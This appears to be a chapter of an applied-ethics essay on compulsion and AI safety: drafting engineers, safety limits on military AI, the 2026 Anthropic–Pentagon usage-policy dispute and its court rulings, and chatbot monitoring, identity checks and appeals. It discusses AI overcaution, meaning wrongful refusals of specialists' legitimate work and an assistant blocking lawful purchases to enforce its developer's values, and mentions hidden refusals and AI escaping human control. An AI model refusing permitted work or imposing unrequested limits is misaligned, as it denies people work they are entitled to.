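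The four officers consented, so nobody needs to show that they had an enforceable duty to serve. Their service does raise a conflict-of-interest problem, since some of their employers sell to the military they advise. It is also a reason not to draft people, because compulsion fails the necessity test as long as good people will volunteer or will come if the government pays them more.

Compulsion also works less well for engineers than for soldiers on guard duty. An officer can see whether a soldier has left his post, but she may not be able to tell whether an engineer is really working on a problem or only pretending to. An engineer who resents being drafted could leave a flaw in the software that nobody finds for years. A draft would bring in the kind of people that vetting programmes are meant to keep away from dangerous systems.

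### A draft for safety work

Someone who accepts the argument for drafting engineers into defence might think it also applies to AI safety. Protection from AI systems that attack hospitals or escape human control is as indispensable as protection from an invading army, and few people have the skills to provide it. In one way, the argument is stronger for safety work, because a frontier developer's engineers help create the danger, while engineers who build weapons for their country are usually responding to a danger others created.

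However, this reason doesn't apply to engineers whose work has nothing to do with the danger, such as those who write payroll software. To justify a draft, a government would also need evidence that the work would reduce the danger. Specialists disagree about which kinds of safety research are useful, so a government might assign most of the engineers it drafted to the wrong problem.

AI safety research also doesn't seem to lack volunteers. Its fellowships turn away most applicants, so more funding would probably achieve more than conscription. The shortage of senior engineers is a better argument for compulsion, since beginners can't easily replace them, but higher pay could attract some of them.

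Drafting engineers can look cheap because the pay they lose doesn't appear in the government's budget. Suppose the government drafts 1,000 engineers who earn $600,000 a year and pays them $60,000. Each loses $540,000 a year, for a total of $540 million. If taxpayers covered this instead, it would cost each of 330 million Americans about $1.64 a year. The safety work would be the same, and most of the engineers might then come willingly.

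A government that wants developers to do more safety work can also make the companies responsible for it. It could require them to fix dangerous faults before releasing a model, and let them reassign staff to do so, as Anthropic did in 2026. Unlike a conscript, an engineer who hated the new work could resign.

Compulsion is most plausibly justified during an emergency. Suppose an AI system is attacking hospitals and only 20 people, all former employees of the company that built it, understand it well enough to stop it. If 15 agree to help and the others refuse because they are on holiday, the government could reasonably order them to help by video call for two days, provided their help is needed. It should pay them and excuse anyone with a serious reason to refuse. Two days' work from a safe place is close to an easy rescue, but two years of compulsory safety research would not be.

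## Who bears the cost of safety limits on military AI?

An engineer drafted for two days of video calls gives up part of a holiday. Safety limits on weapons can do much greater harm, often to soldiers. If an army's drone-defence system needs a person to approve each shot, a drone may get through and kill somebody while that person is deciding. If the army drops the rule, the system will sometimes fire at the wrong thing, such as an airliner or one of the army's own helicopters. Longer testing involves a similar choice, because soldiers have to do without the system while engineers look for its faults. Soldiers have little say in either choice, since they must use the equipment they are ordered to use.

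### Friendly aircraft and the Patriot

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them with or without an operator's approval. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both men on board. The computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry found that the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed, and that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

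On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system was in automatic mode when its crew readied the launchers, so it fired without an order.

The Patriots also saved lives. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that they had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, definitely succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. With two million chances, even an error rate of one in a million would produce two shootings.

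A person approved the shot at the Tornado, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved its crew. In a similar case in December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American jets over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The crew of the destroyed jet ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, published a year later, found that the ship's crew had mistaken the jets for enemy cruise missiles and that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available to him.

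Human approval helps only if the person approving has enough time and some information that doesn't come from the system itself. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but American policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

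### How much danger must soldiers accept to spare civilians?

In an invented case, soldiers are holding the edge of a town while enemy teams fire mortars at them from between the houses. An AI system can locate a mortar team and strike it within five seconds. Under an approval rule, an officer must first check video from a drone. This takes another 40 seconds, and some teams fire again before the strike arrives. The army expects these deaths over a month:

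| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers killed by mortars | 7 | 3 |
| Soldiers killed by the system's mistakes | 0 | 1 |
| Civilians killed by the system's mistakes | 2 | 10 |

The rule costs the lives of three soldiers overall and spares eight civilians.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that soldiers must try to prevent civilian deaths, not just avoid intending them, even at some risk to themselves. One of his examples comes from the memoir of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War. Richards and his comrades were clearing cellars in a French village, and the safest method for them was to throw in a grenade before looking. They shouted a warning first, although this gave any Germans inside a chance to attack them. At one cellar they had shouted twice and were about to pull the pins when a young woman answered.

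Walzer would support the approval rule, because the officer's check is much like Richards's shout. He also thinks there is a limit to the risk soldiers must take, though he doesn't give a figure. He would probably not require the check if it led to the loss of half the unit.

Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argued in 2005 that a state should put its own soldiers' safety ahead of the safety of civilians who are neither its citizens nor under its control. David Luban, a philosopher of law, defends Walzer against them in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*. He objects to soldiers making themselves safer by shifting danger onto civilians, an objection that doesn't depend on soldiers' lives being worth less. He thinks foreign civilians are owed the same care as the soldiers' compatriots. If the town were in the army's own country, few commanders would drop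 the approval rule when doing so would kill eight more of their fellow citizens, so on Luban's view they should keep it in a foreign town too.

Cheryl Abbate objects in *Assuming Risk* (2014) that soldiers have other duties, including to their comrades and the people they are defending, that can conflict with a duty to take risks for civilians. This is clearly right in some cases. If losing those soldiers let the enemy break through and massacre a village behind the line, following the rule would kill more civilians than it saved. But without such a danger, it's hard to see how an officer's duty to three soldiers could outweigh the lives of eight civilians who threaten nobody.

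Bradley Strawser's *Moral Predators* (2010) argues that it is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve a good aim in a way that safer means could not. So armies should send a robot to defuse a bomb if it can do the job as well as a person. Strawser was defending remotely piloted drones, and he did not extend the argument to weapons that make lethal decisions by themselves. His principle allows the approval rule as long as the soldiers' extra risk is the only way to spare the civilians, but would forbid it if a second sensor could detect civilians just as reliably in two seconds.

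All of these writers would have reason to oppose the rule if the officer's check didn't work. Suppose he is tired, receives 40 alerts an hour and catches only one mistake in ten. About four soldiers then die under the rule for one civilian saved. Walzer and Luban ask soldiers to take risks that protect civilians, but this risk protects hardly any.

An army that keeps the rule should first spend money to reduce the number of deaths the rule causes. For instance, it could employ more officers to check the video or buy better cameras. Unlike the workers at Whirlpool, the soldiers can't refuse the extra danger, so they have a strong case that taxpayers should bear as much of the cost as possible.

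### Weaker standards for military AI

Soldiers can also die because testing delays a useful system. Suppose a new system would save two soldiers a month, and six more months of testing would find a fault that would otherwise kill 20 people. The delay would then lead to 12 deaths but prevent 20. Nobody knows beforehand whether a system has such a fault, so armies need a standard for how safe a system must be before they use it.

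Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argue that armies are adopting AI under weaker standards than older defence systems had to meet. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they trace today's standards to the first risk analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones, and of citing an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify faster military adoption. In their view, the public should decide through democratic debate how much risk to life is acceptable.

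The Pentagon's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, shows how strict the older approach can be. It rates a potentially fatal hazard as improbable only if the chance that it occurs during an item's life is below one in a million. If the chance is above one in a thousand, the risk counts as high, and a very senior official must accept it before anyone uses the item. A targeting system that killed the wrong person once in every 100 strikes would far exceed the one-in-a-thousand threshold within weeks.

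It would be very hard to show that a language model meets such a standard. To be 95% confident that a model makes fewer than one fatal mistake per million decisions, engineers would need to test it on about three million decisions without seeing a fatal mistake. The tests would also have to resemble real battles, which no one can fully predict.

Opponents of a strict standard can argue that AI should be compared with the alternative rather than with perfection. If trained officers misidentify one target in 50 and the system misidentifies one in 100, a strict standard that keeps the system out of use could lead to more deaths among civilians as well as soldiers. This is a good reason to let officials openly accept a higher risk, as the old standard already does, but they would still need the measurements to know which error rate was lower. A system may also make many more decisions than the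 officers did, and repeat the same error everywhere at once.

Soldiers bear much of the cost if testing misses a fault. The Feres decision stops them from suing the government, and Boyle v. United Technologies (1988) makes it hard to sue the manufacturer. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, drowned after a crash off the coast of Virginia. His father claimed that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't. The duty to warn matters for AI because a company that builds a model may know more about how it fails than the army that buys it.

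### The uses Anthropic refused

In 2026, a dispute about such a warning reached two courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side contests. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using a special version of Anthropic's Claude models since March 2025. The usage policy for that version allowed some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

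That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involvement, might one day be critical to national defence. But he said that today's models were not reliable enough, and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American soldiers and civilians. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

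Amodei objected to surveillance mainly on grounds of values. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that this was lawful only because the law had not caught up with AI.

Before Amodei published his statement, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the company's limits could put soldiers at risk. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, he said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Both sides claimed to be protecting soldiers. Parnell was worried that a tool might not work when soldiers needed it, while Amodei was worried that it might attack the wrong people.

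On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

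At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The Pentagon made two formal designations on 3 March, each under a different law, and told Anthropic on 4 March. That day Emil Michael, the official who had called the company an unacceptable security threat in a memo, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". They did not reach a deal. Anthropic sued in California over one designation and the wider bans, and in Washington over the other.

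### Why the courts disagreed

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it 2 to 1. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the laws are worded differently.

The California case concerned section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that this language refers to covert attacks, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Washington case concerned section 4713, a 2018 provision that covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain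 tasks was manipulation. He accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part, but said section 4713 didn't require one.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage. Her reading seems better. National Law Review observes that, on the majority's reading, a software company could count as a supply chain risk because it can push updates or cut off customers who don't pay.

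The courts also saw the facts differently. Lin found that Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the company had no technical means to enforce its military usage policy, which was only a contractual limit. Katsas was concerned about the earlier stage of training. He wrote that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk. The opinion also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In the one such incident that Lin discussed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

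These findings are more compatible than they look. A company that can't alter a delivered model can still train the next one to refuse a task. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and Lin noted that officials had never explained why those tests would miss a hidden refusal. Tests can't cover every situation in a war, so Katsas's worry has some basis. It would apply to any supplier's model, though, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies'.

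The judges disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. She relied on Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance" and on Michael's memo, which complained about the company's increasingly hostile conduct in the press. The appeals court thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but it doesn't easily explain why Hegseth tried to stop military suppliers from using it for unrelated work, such as a boot supplier's payroll.

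Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, and that nobody had seriously considered milder measures. The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic could respond afterwards, and accepted that Hegseth could prefer a clean break to a slow review of each use of Claude. It held that the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedures was harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

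Both rulings can stand. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation and most of the wider bans, while the Pentagon may use section 4713 to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company as arguing that the panel had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to reach every government contractor. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that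 the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Refusing to buy, penalising refusal and compelling supply

The two sides agreed on more than their legal dispute may suggest. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. Amodei called that choice the Pentagon's prerogative and offered to help it move to another company. Refusing to buy from Anthropic isn't compulsion, because the company had no right to the Pentagon's business.

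The Pentagon had good reason to refuse. Voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a president who sends soldiers into a bad war. Soldiers also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, this was a terrible idea, because no unit under attack should have to wait for a company's answer. Anthropic later said that it had never believed private companies should take part in operational decisions.

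But declining to supply a weapon is different from commanding the people who use it. A company that makes climbing rope may refuse to sell it for towing tanks, and the army can buy a cable from another company. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. If that was true, Anthropic's refusal did soldiers little harm, beyond whatever they lost during the switch. An army has a weaker case for making a supplier give in when it depends less on that supplier.

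The government needs a much stronger justification for penalising a company that refuses to sell than for refusing to buy from it. Keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon may be defensible, because a faulty model can endanger soldiers no matter which company installed it. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic had no such purpose, and the government conceded in court that no statute authorised it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A penalty of that size for declining to sell something is a form of compulsion. It also fails the necessity test, because the Pentagon could have protected its systems by ending the contract and telling its contractors to use other models for military work.

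Such penalties can make soldiers less safe. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. An engineer who finds that a model often mistakes ambulances for troop carriers should tell the army at once. If her company could lose billions by insisting on the point, its managers will be tempted to keep quiet, and soldiers and civilians could be hurt as a result.

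The government can go further and compel a company to supply it. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept contracts that are necessary for national defence and fulfil them ahead of other work. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual could go to prison for up to a year. The government used the act during the Covid-19 pandemic to order ventilators from General Motors.

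It is unclear whether the act could have forced Anthropic to change Claude. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may generally reject a priority order if the customer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its regular terms, and that it had never supplied a version of Claude without the two bans. The government could have replied that it already had the model and only wanted the restrictions lifted. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court had to decide.

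Compulsion would be easiest to defend if a company tried to withdraw a working system during a war. If soldiers relied on its software to stop incoming missiles and no one else could replace it for three months, the government could reasonably order the company to keep supplying it until then at a fair price. The company would be doing what it had already agreed was safe, and the burden on it would be small compared with the loss of soldiers' lives.

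An order to supply a model for fully autonomous weapons would be much harder to justify, because the company objects that the model would kill the wrong people. Before overruling the company, the government should run its own tests and publish as many of the results as it safely can. A named official should then accept the remaining risk, as the older safety standard requires. If the tests showed the company was wrong, and soldiers were dying because they lacked the system, the government would have a strong case for overruling the company.

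None of this would justify compelling Anthropic to help with mass surveillance of Americans. A duty to help keep soldiers safe wouldn't cover it, because a database of Americans' movements doesn't protect soldiers from mortars. The government would need to justify the surveillance separately, and the people being watched would bear most of the burden.

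## What can be required of people who use AI?

Companies, like governments, can watch people through AI. Those that run chatbots scan their customers' conversations for signs of danger, and nearly all of those customers are harmless. They also check some users' identities, refuse to answer some questions and occasionally report users to the police.

### What companies ask of their users

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for ChatGPT users who may be planning violence. Automated systems scan conversations and behaviour, and trained staff read whatever the systems flag. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to investigators. OpenAI tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. Users can appeal a ban.

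OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company didn't say how many led to arrests. It reports child sexual abuse far more often. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, all sent to the American clearing house for them. Governments asked OpenAI for user data fewer than 800 times in the same period, so most of what the authorities hear about its users starts with a report from the company.

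Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days and asks some users to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the request may appear when someone opens certain features or during a routine check. The user needs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic can look at them, for instance to review an appeal, but says it doesn't train models on them.

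Refusals affect users who are never asked to verify their identity. In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons, even if the question "appears harmless" (Engadget, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). ChatGPT will also tell adults less about how past mass attackers obtained and used their weapons, which will hinder historians of terrorism as well as people who want to imitate the attackers.

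Companies reserve some functions for people they have approved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown software flaws without human oversight. When the model launched in September, Fortune (2026) reported that only certain partners would get its most advanced cyber functions. Customers of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems, got a version that wouldn't develop exploits.

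### A million false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, 12,000 of whom are planning an attack. A filter meant to detect planned violence catches 90% of them, or 10,800 people, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent users, or about 1.2 million people every week. More than 99% of the people it flags are therefore innocent.

Staff can correct most of these mistakes. Suppose reviewers read each flagged conversation, clear 99% of the innocent people and recognise 90% of the offenders, and investigators then do the same at the same rates for the remaining cases.

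| | Innocent people | Offenders | Share who are offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 1,200,000 | 10,800 | 0.9% |
| Still suspected after review | 12,000 | 9,720 | 45% |
| Still suspected after investigation | 120 | 8,748 | 98.6% |

This result depends heavily on the number of offenders. If there were only 120, about 87 would remain after three rounds of checking, alongside the 120 innocent people, so most of those remaining would be innocent. The rounds may also make the same mistakes. A novelist's convincing murder plot, for example, could mislead the filter, the reviewer and the investigator for the same reason.

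A company's response to a flagged person should therefore depend on how thoroughly it has checked the flag. A flag alone can justify withholding one answer and having somebody read the conversation. Reading it is intrusive if it is about, for example, the user's divorce, so the reviewer should at first see only the flagged part, without the user's name. After the review, when the odds that the suspicion is correct are roughly even, the company could suspend the account briefly if it gives the user a reason and a quick way to respond. A permanent ban or a report to the police requires specific evidence about that person. In an emergency, the company may have to act before it finishes checking, but it should then finish quickly.

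Reviewing flagged conversations properly is expensive. At five minutes each, reviewing 1.2 million in a week would take about 2,500 full-time staff, and a company might be tempted to ban people automatically instead. If it can't afford to review its flags, it should make the filter less sensitive or limit what a flag triggers.

### When should a company call the police?

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a user who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account without alerting them. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company said it had not seen credible and imminent planning at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI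 promises Canada tighter safety protocols* reports that the company has since promised more flexible criteria, under which it would have reported the account.

Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Suppose 1,000 users write equally alarming things and one of them will kill eight people. If the company reports them all, the police will visit 999 people who would have hurt nobody. Reporting them all is worth it if officers have a good chance of stopping the killer and the other visits are short conversations on the doorstep. It is much harder to defend if people go to jail while the police investigate.

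This happened to a Brazilian farmer whom the police accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and they held him for 54 days. Rijo notes that the farmer denies guilt, and that his lawyer complains investigators received only his messages and not ChatGPT's replies. If 999 innocent people each spent 54 days in jail, they would lose almost 148 years in total. A company should therefore require stronger evidence before it reports someone in a country where the police are likely to jail him before investigating.

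Reports can also protect people. In a Florida case, OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. The police found that he had also been harassing her, and he pleaded guilty to three felonies, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). The officer who read the file said that it, too, contained only the man's side of the conversation. In this case, the woman's screenshots supplied other evidence. Without such evidence, a reader may be unable to tell a threat from a line in a story that the chatbot was helping to write, so companies should also hand over the chatbot's relevant replies.

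BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that after the shooting, Canada's government threatened a new law on reporting, while experts urged caution. British Columbia later sued OpenAI for not alerting the police, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. If companies face heavy penalties for missing a killer and none for reporting innocent people, they will report far too many innocent people. Any law that requires reports should also require companies to publish how many turned out to be mistaken. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including that number.

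### Terms of service and the price of leaving

Companies can reply that every user accepted their terms. This is a good reply when users know what they are accepting and get something in return, as when a security researcher shows her passport to obtain a more powerful tool. It is less convincing when an identity check appears halfway through a project, or when a general clause about reviewing content turns out to mean that the police may contact the user. The terms also can't bind people who never saw them, such as a colleague whose emails a user pastes into a chatbot.

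Another reply is that a company may choose what it sells. An AI company doesn't have to write a bomb-making manual, just as a bookshop doesn't have to stock one. This supports refusing requests and reserving features for some users, but not monitoring users or reporting them to the police. A bookshop's right to choose its stock doesn't give it a right to search customers' bags.

Both replies depend on how easily a user can switch providers. Suppose a freelance programmer earns $90,000 a year and would earn $30,000 less without AI. If only one provider asks for her passport, she can refuse and switch to another in an afternoon. If the few providers good enough for her work all ask for it, refusing costs her $30,000 a year, so her clicking "I agree" is weak evidence that she consented freely.

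A provider's freedom to choose its customers also shrinks as they come to depend on it. English common law long required innkeepers to take in any traveller who could pay and behaved decently, partly because a traveller turned away at night might find no other inn. An AI company that people depend on for their living is in a similar position. It may refuse dangerous requests, but its reason should relate to the danger, and it shouldn't ban people on a whim.

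The third justification is that each user accepts a small burden to prevent serious harm to others. This still applies when people can't easily stop using the service. Keeping one user's records doesn't save anyone, so the justification is based on fairness rather than a duty to rescue others when doing so is easy. Fairness requires that others share the burden too. OpenAI lets some organisations opt out of having their data kept, by arrangement. Such an exemption is fair only if the company can detect misuse in some other way.

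The measure must also work. Monitoring a billion users of one model achieves little if an attacker can do the same damage with a freely downloadable model that has no filter. The burden must be small too, and for some people it isn't.

### Can a built-in limit coerce people?

Some philosophers think that limits built into AI can wrong users even if no one monitors or reports them. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the argument. In one of their examples, a personal assistant won't let its owner buy meat because that conflicts with the values its developer gave it. It doesn't order her to be a vegetarian. It just stops her from acting as she wants, much as a self-driving car might refuse to go above a certain speed. The argument needs four claims:

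1. The people who set an AI's limits can coerce its users.
2. This coercion would be unjustified, because reasonable people disagree about values and no one can show that the developer's are correct.
3. Giving everyone affected a say could justify it.
4. Leaving the decision to experts could not prevent unjustified coercion.

To support the first claim, they point out that an abusive partner can coerce someone by limiting her use of her bank account. The comparison is imperfect, because she owns the money, while people who use AI don't own the AI. But if every bank refused to serve someone, she would also have a serious complaint, even though she owned none of the banks.

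The strongest reply, which Steingrüber and Baum develop themselves, is that a user isn't coerced as long as she can freely go elsewhere. The meat-eater can use a different assistant or walk to the butcher, and is no more coerced than a customer in a vegan supermarket. She would be coerced only if one assistant became the standard way to shop and doing without it was very difficult. Governments could therefore prevent coercion by making sure people can always choose between AIs with different limits. If that works, experts can set the limits after all, and the fourth claim fails.

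If an assistant refuses a request about meat, it is reasonable to tell the user to try another assistant. That is a poor answer for nerve agents, because if nine assistants refuse to help a poisoner and a tenth agrees, the nine refusals protect nobody. Limits on the worst dangers must leave users no way around them, so whoever imposes those limits has to justify coercing users.

The second claim is weakest in these cases, because hardly anyone thinks a company should help with mass murder. Steingrüber and Baum worry that people with very different values could agree on too little to regulate AI effectively, but limits that nobody can escape should be few. Every provider could refuse to help with attacks that might kill many people, and each could decide for itself how to handle requests about meat, politics and the details of old massacres. People would still disagree about what counts as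 helping with an attack, and specialists would bear most of the consequences.

### Security researchers and biologists

A virologist working on a vaccine has to ask how a virus gets into human cells, which an attacker would also ask. A security researcher may have to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Filters therefore wrongly block these people's requests much more often than other users' requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

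A low average refusal rate can hide frequent wrongful refusals in one profession. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported in January 2026 that a new filter system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Suppose virologists send one request in 10,000 and a filter wrongly refuses 30% of theirs. This would add 0.003 percentage points to the average, so the filter could look excellent even if it made the model much less useful to virologists. Companies should publish wrongful refusal rates for each affected profession.

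They have tried to solve the problem by approving specialists individually. To join Daybreak on her own, a security researcher needs a paid plan, a physical security key for signing in and an identity check, and OpenAI warns that completing these steps doesn't guarantee approval. These are reasonable requirements for a tool that could help someone shut down a hospital, and we ask more of people who want to handle explosives.

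However, individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. As of 30 November, OpenAI offered reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra only through organisations approved for the higher tier, Daybreak Red. A bank's security staff can therefore get help that a freelancer can't, even if the freelancer is better at finding flaws in hospital software.

OpenAI has some reason to prefer organisations, since they can control who uses the tool and are easier to hold responsible for misuse. But employment by a large company, like nationality, is a poor substitute for judging the person. OpenAI says in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that it wants to equip trusted defenders "everywhere" before attackers use AI at scale. To do that, it will need a way to approve good freelancers, perhaps by letting a hospital or professional body vouch for them. Similarly, a biologist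 whom the government has already cleared to handle dangerous pathogens shouldn't have to prove from scratch to every AI company that she can be trusted.

### People without the right papers

Identity checks are a minor nuisance for someone with a valid passport. Anthropic doesn't accept expired documents, digital driving licences or temporary paper IDs. These rules make forgery harder, but they exclude refugees whose passports have expired and users waiting for a new licence after a theft. The World Bank has estimated that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity.

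A valid identity document may not be enough to pass verification. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer says the system rejected his Taiwanese identity card because it was in Chinese and his account was in English, and that he then couldn't try again with his passport. Nobody has confirmed his story, but an automated system could easily make this mistake.

None of these people has done anything suspicious, so they aren't liable to lose the service. If a company can't identify them, it may have to withhold its AI's most dangerous functions, but it doesn't have to withhold help with a job application. It should also let them prove their identity in another way, such as in person at a post office or through an employer.

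### What is a refused user owed?

In August 2026, OpenAI told people who failed a Daybreak check that the process did "not support retries or appeals". By November, it was letting some of them try again, but its support staff still couldn't overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also admitted that it had removed some people's access because of its own technical error, and invited them to reapply without promising to restore their access. OpenAI was right to recheck people it might have approved wrongly. But since the mistake was its own, it should have put them at the front of the queue and decided their cases within days.

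Losing access to AI harms most users much less than suspension harms a nuclear worker, so not every user needs the same written reasons and hearing. But when losing access threatens someone's income, they should get reasons and an appeal to a person who took no part in the first decision and can reverse it.

A company can't tell users exactly how its filters work, because attackers would use the information. It can still tell a user whether it couldn't read her passport or suspects her of planning a crime. If it suspects a crime and has told the police, it may have to delay the explanation while they investigate.

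Hearing appeals costs too little to justify refusing them. In the false-alarm example, reviewers would leave about 21,700 people under suspicion each week. If the company suspended them all and every one of them appealed, it would need about 270 full-time staff to spend half an hour on each appeal. At $100,000 each, they would cost $27 million a year, or just over two cents per user.

A banned user who wins her appeal should get back her subscription fee for the time she lost, and even a user who loses should normally be able to download her own work. If a freelancer lost a contract because of a mistaken ban and no other provider could have replaced the service, the company should also compensate her for at least part of that loss. Other users benefit from the monitoring that misidentified her and can easily afford to share the cost of compensating her.

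## What can be required of the general public?

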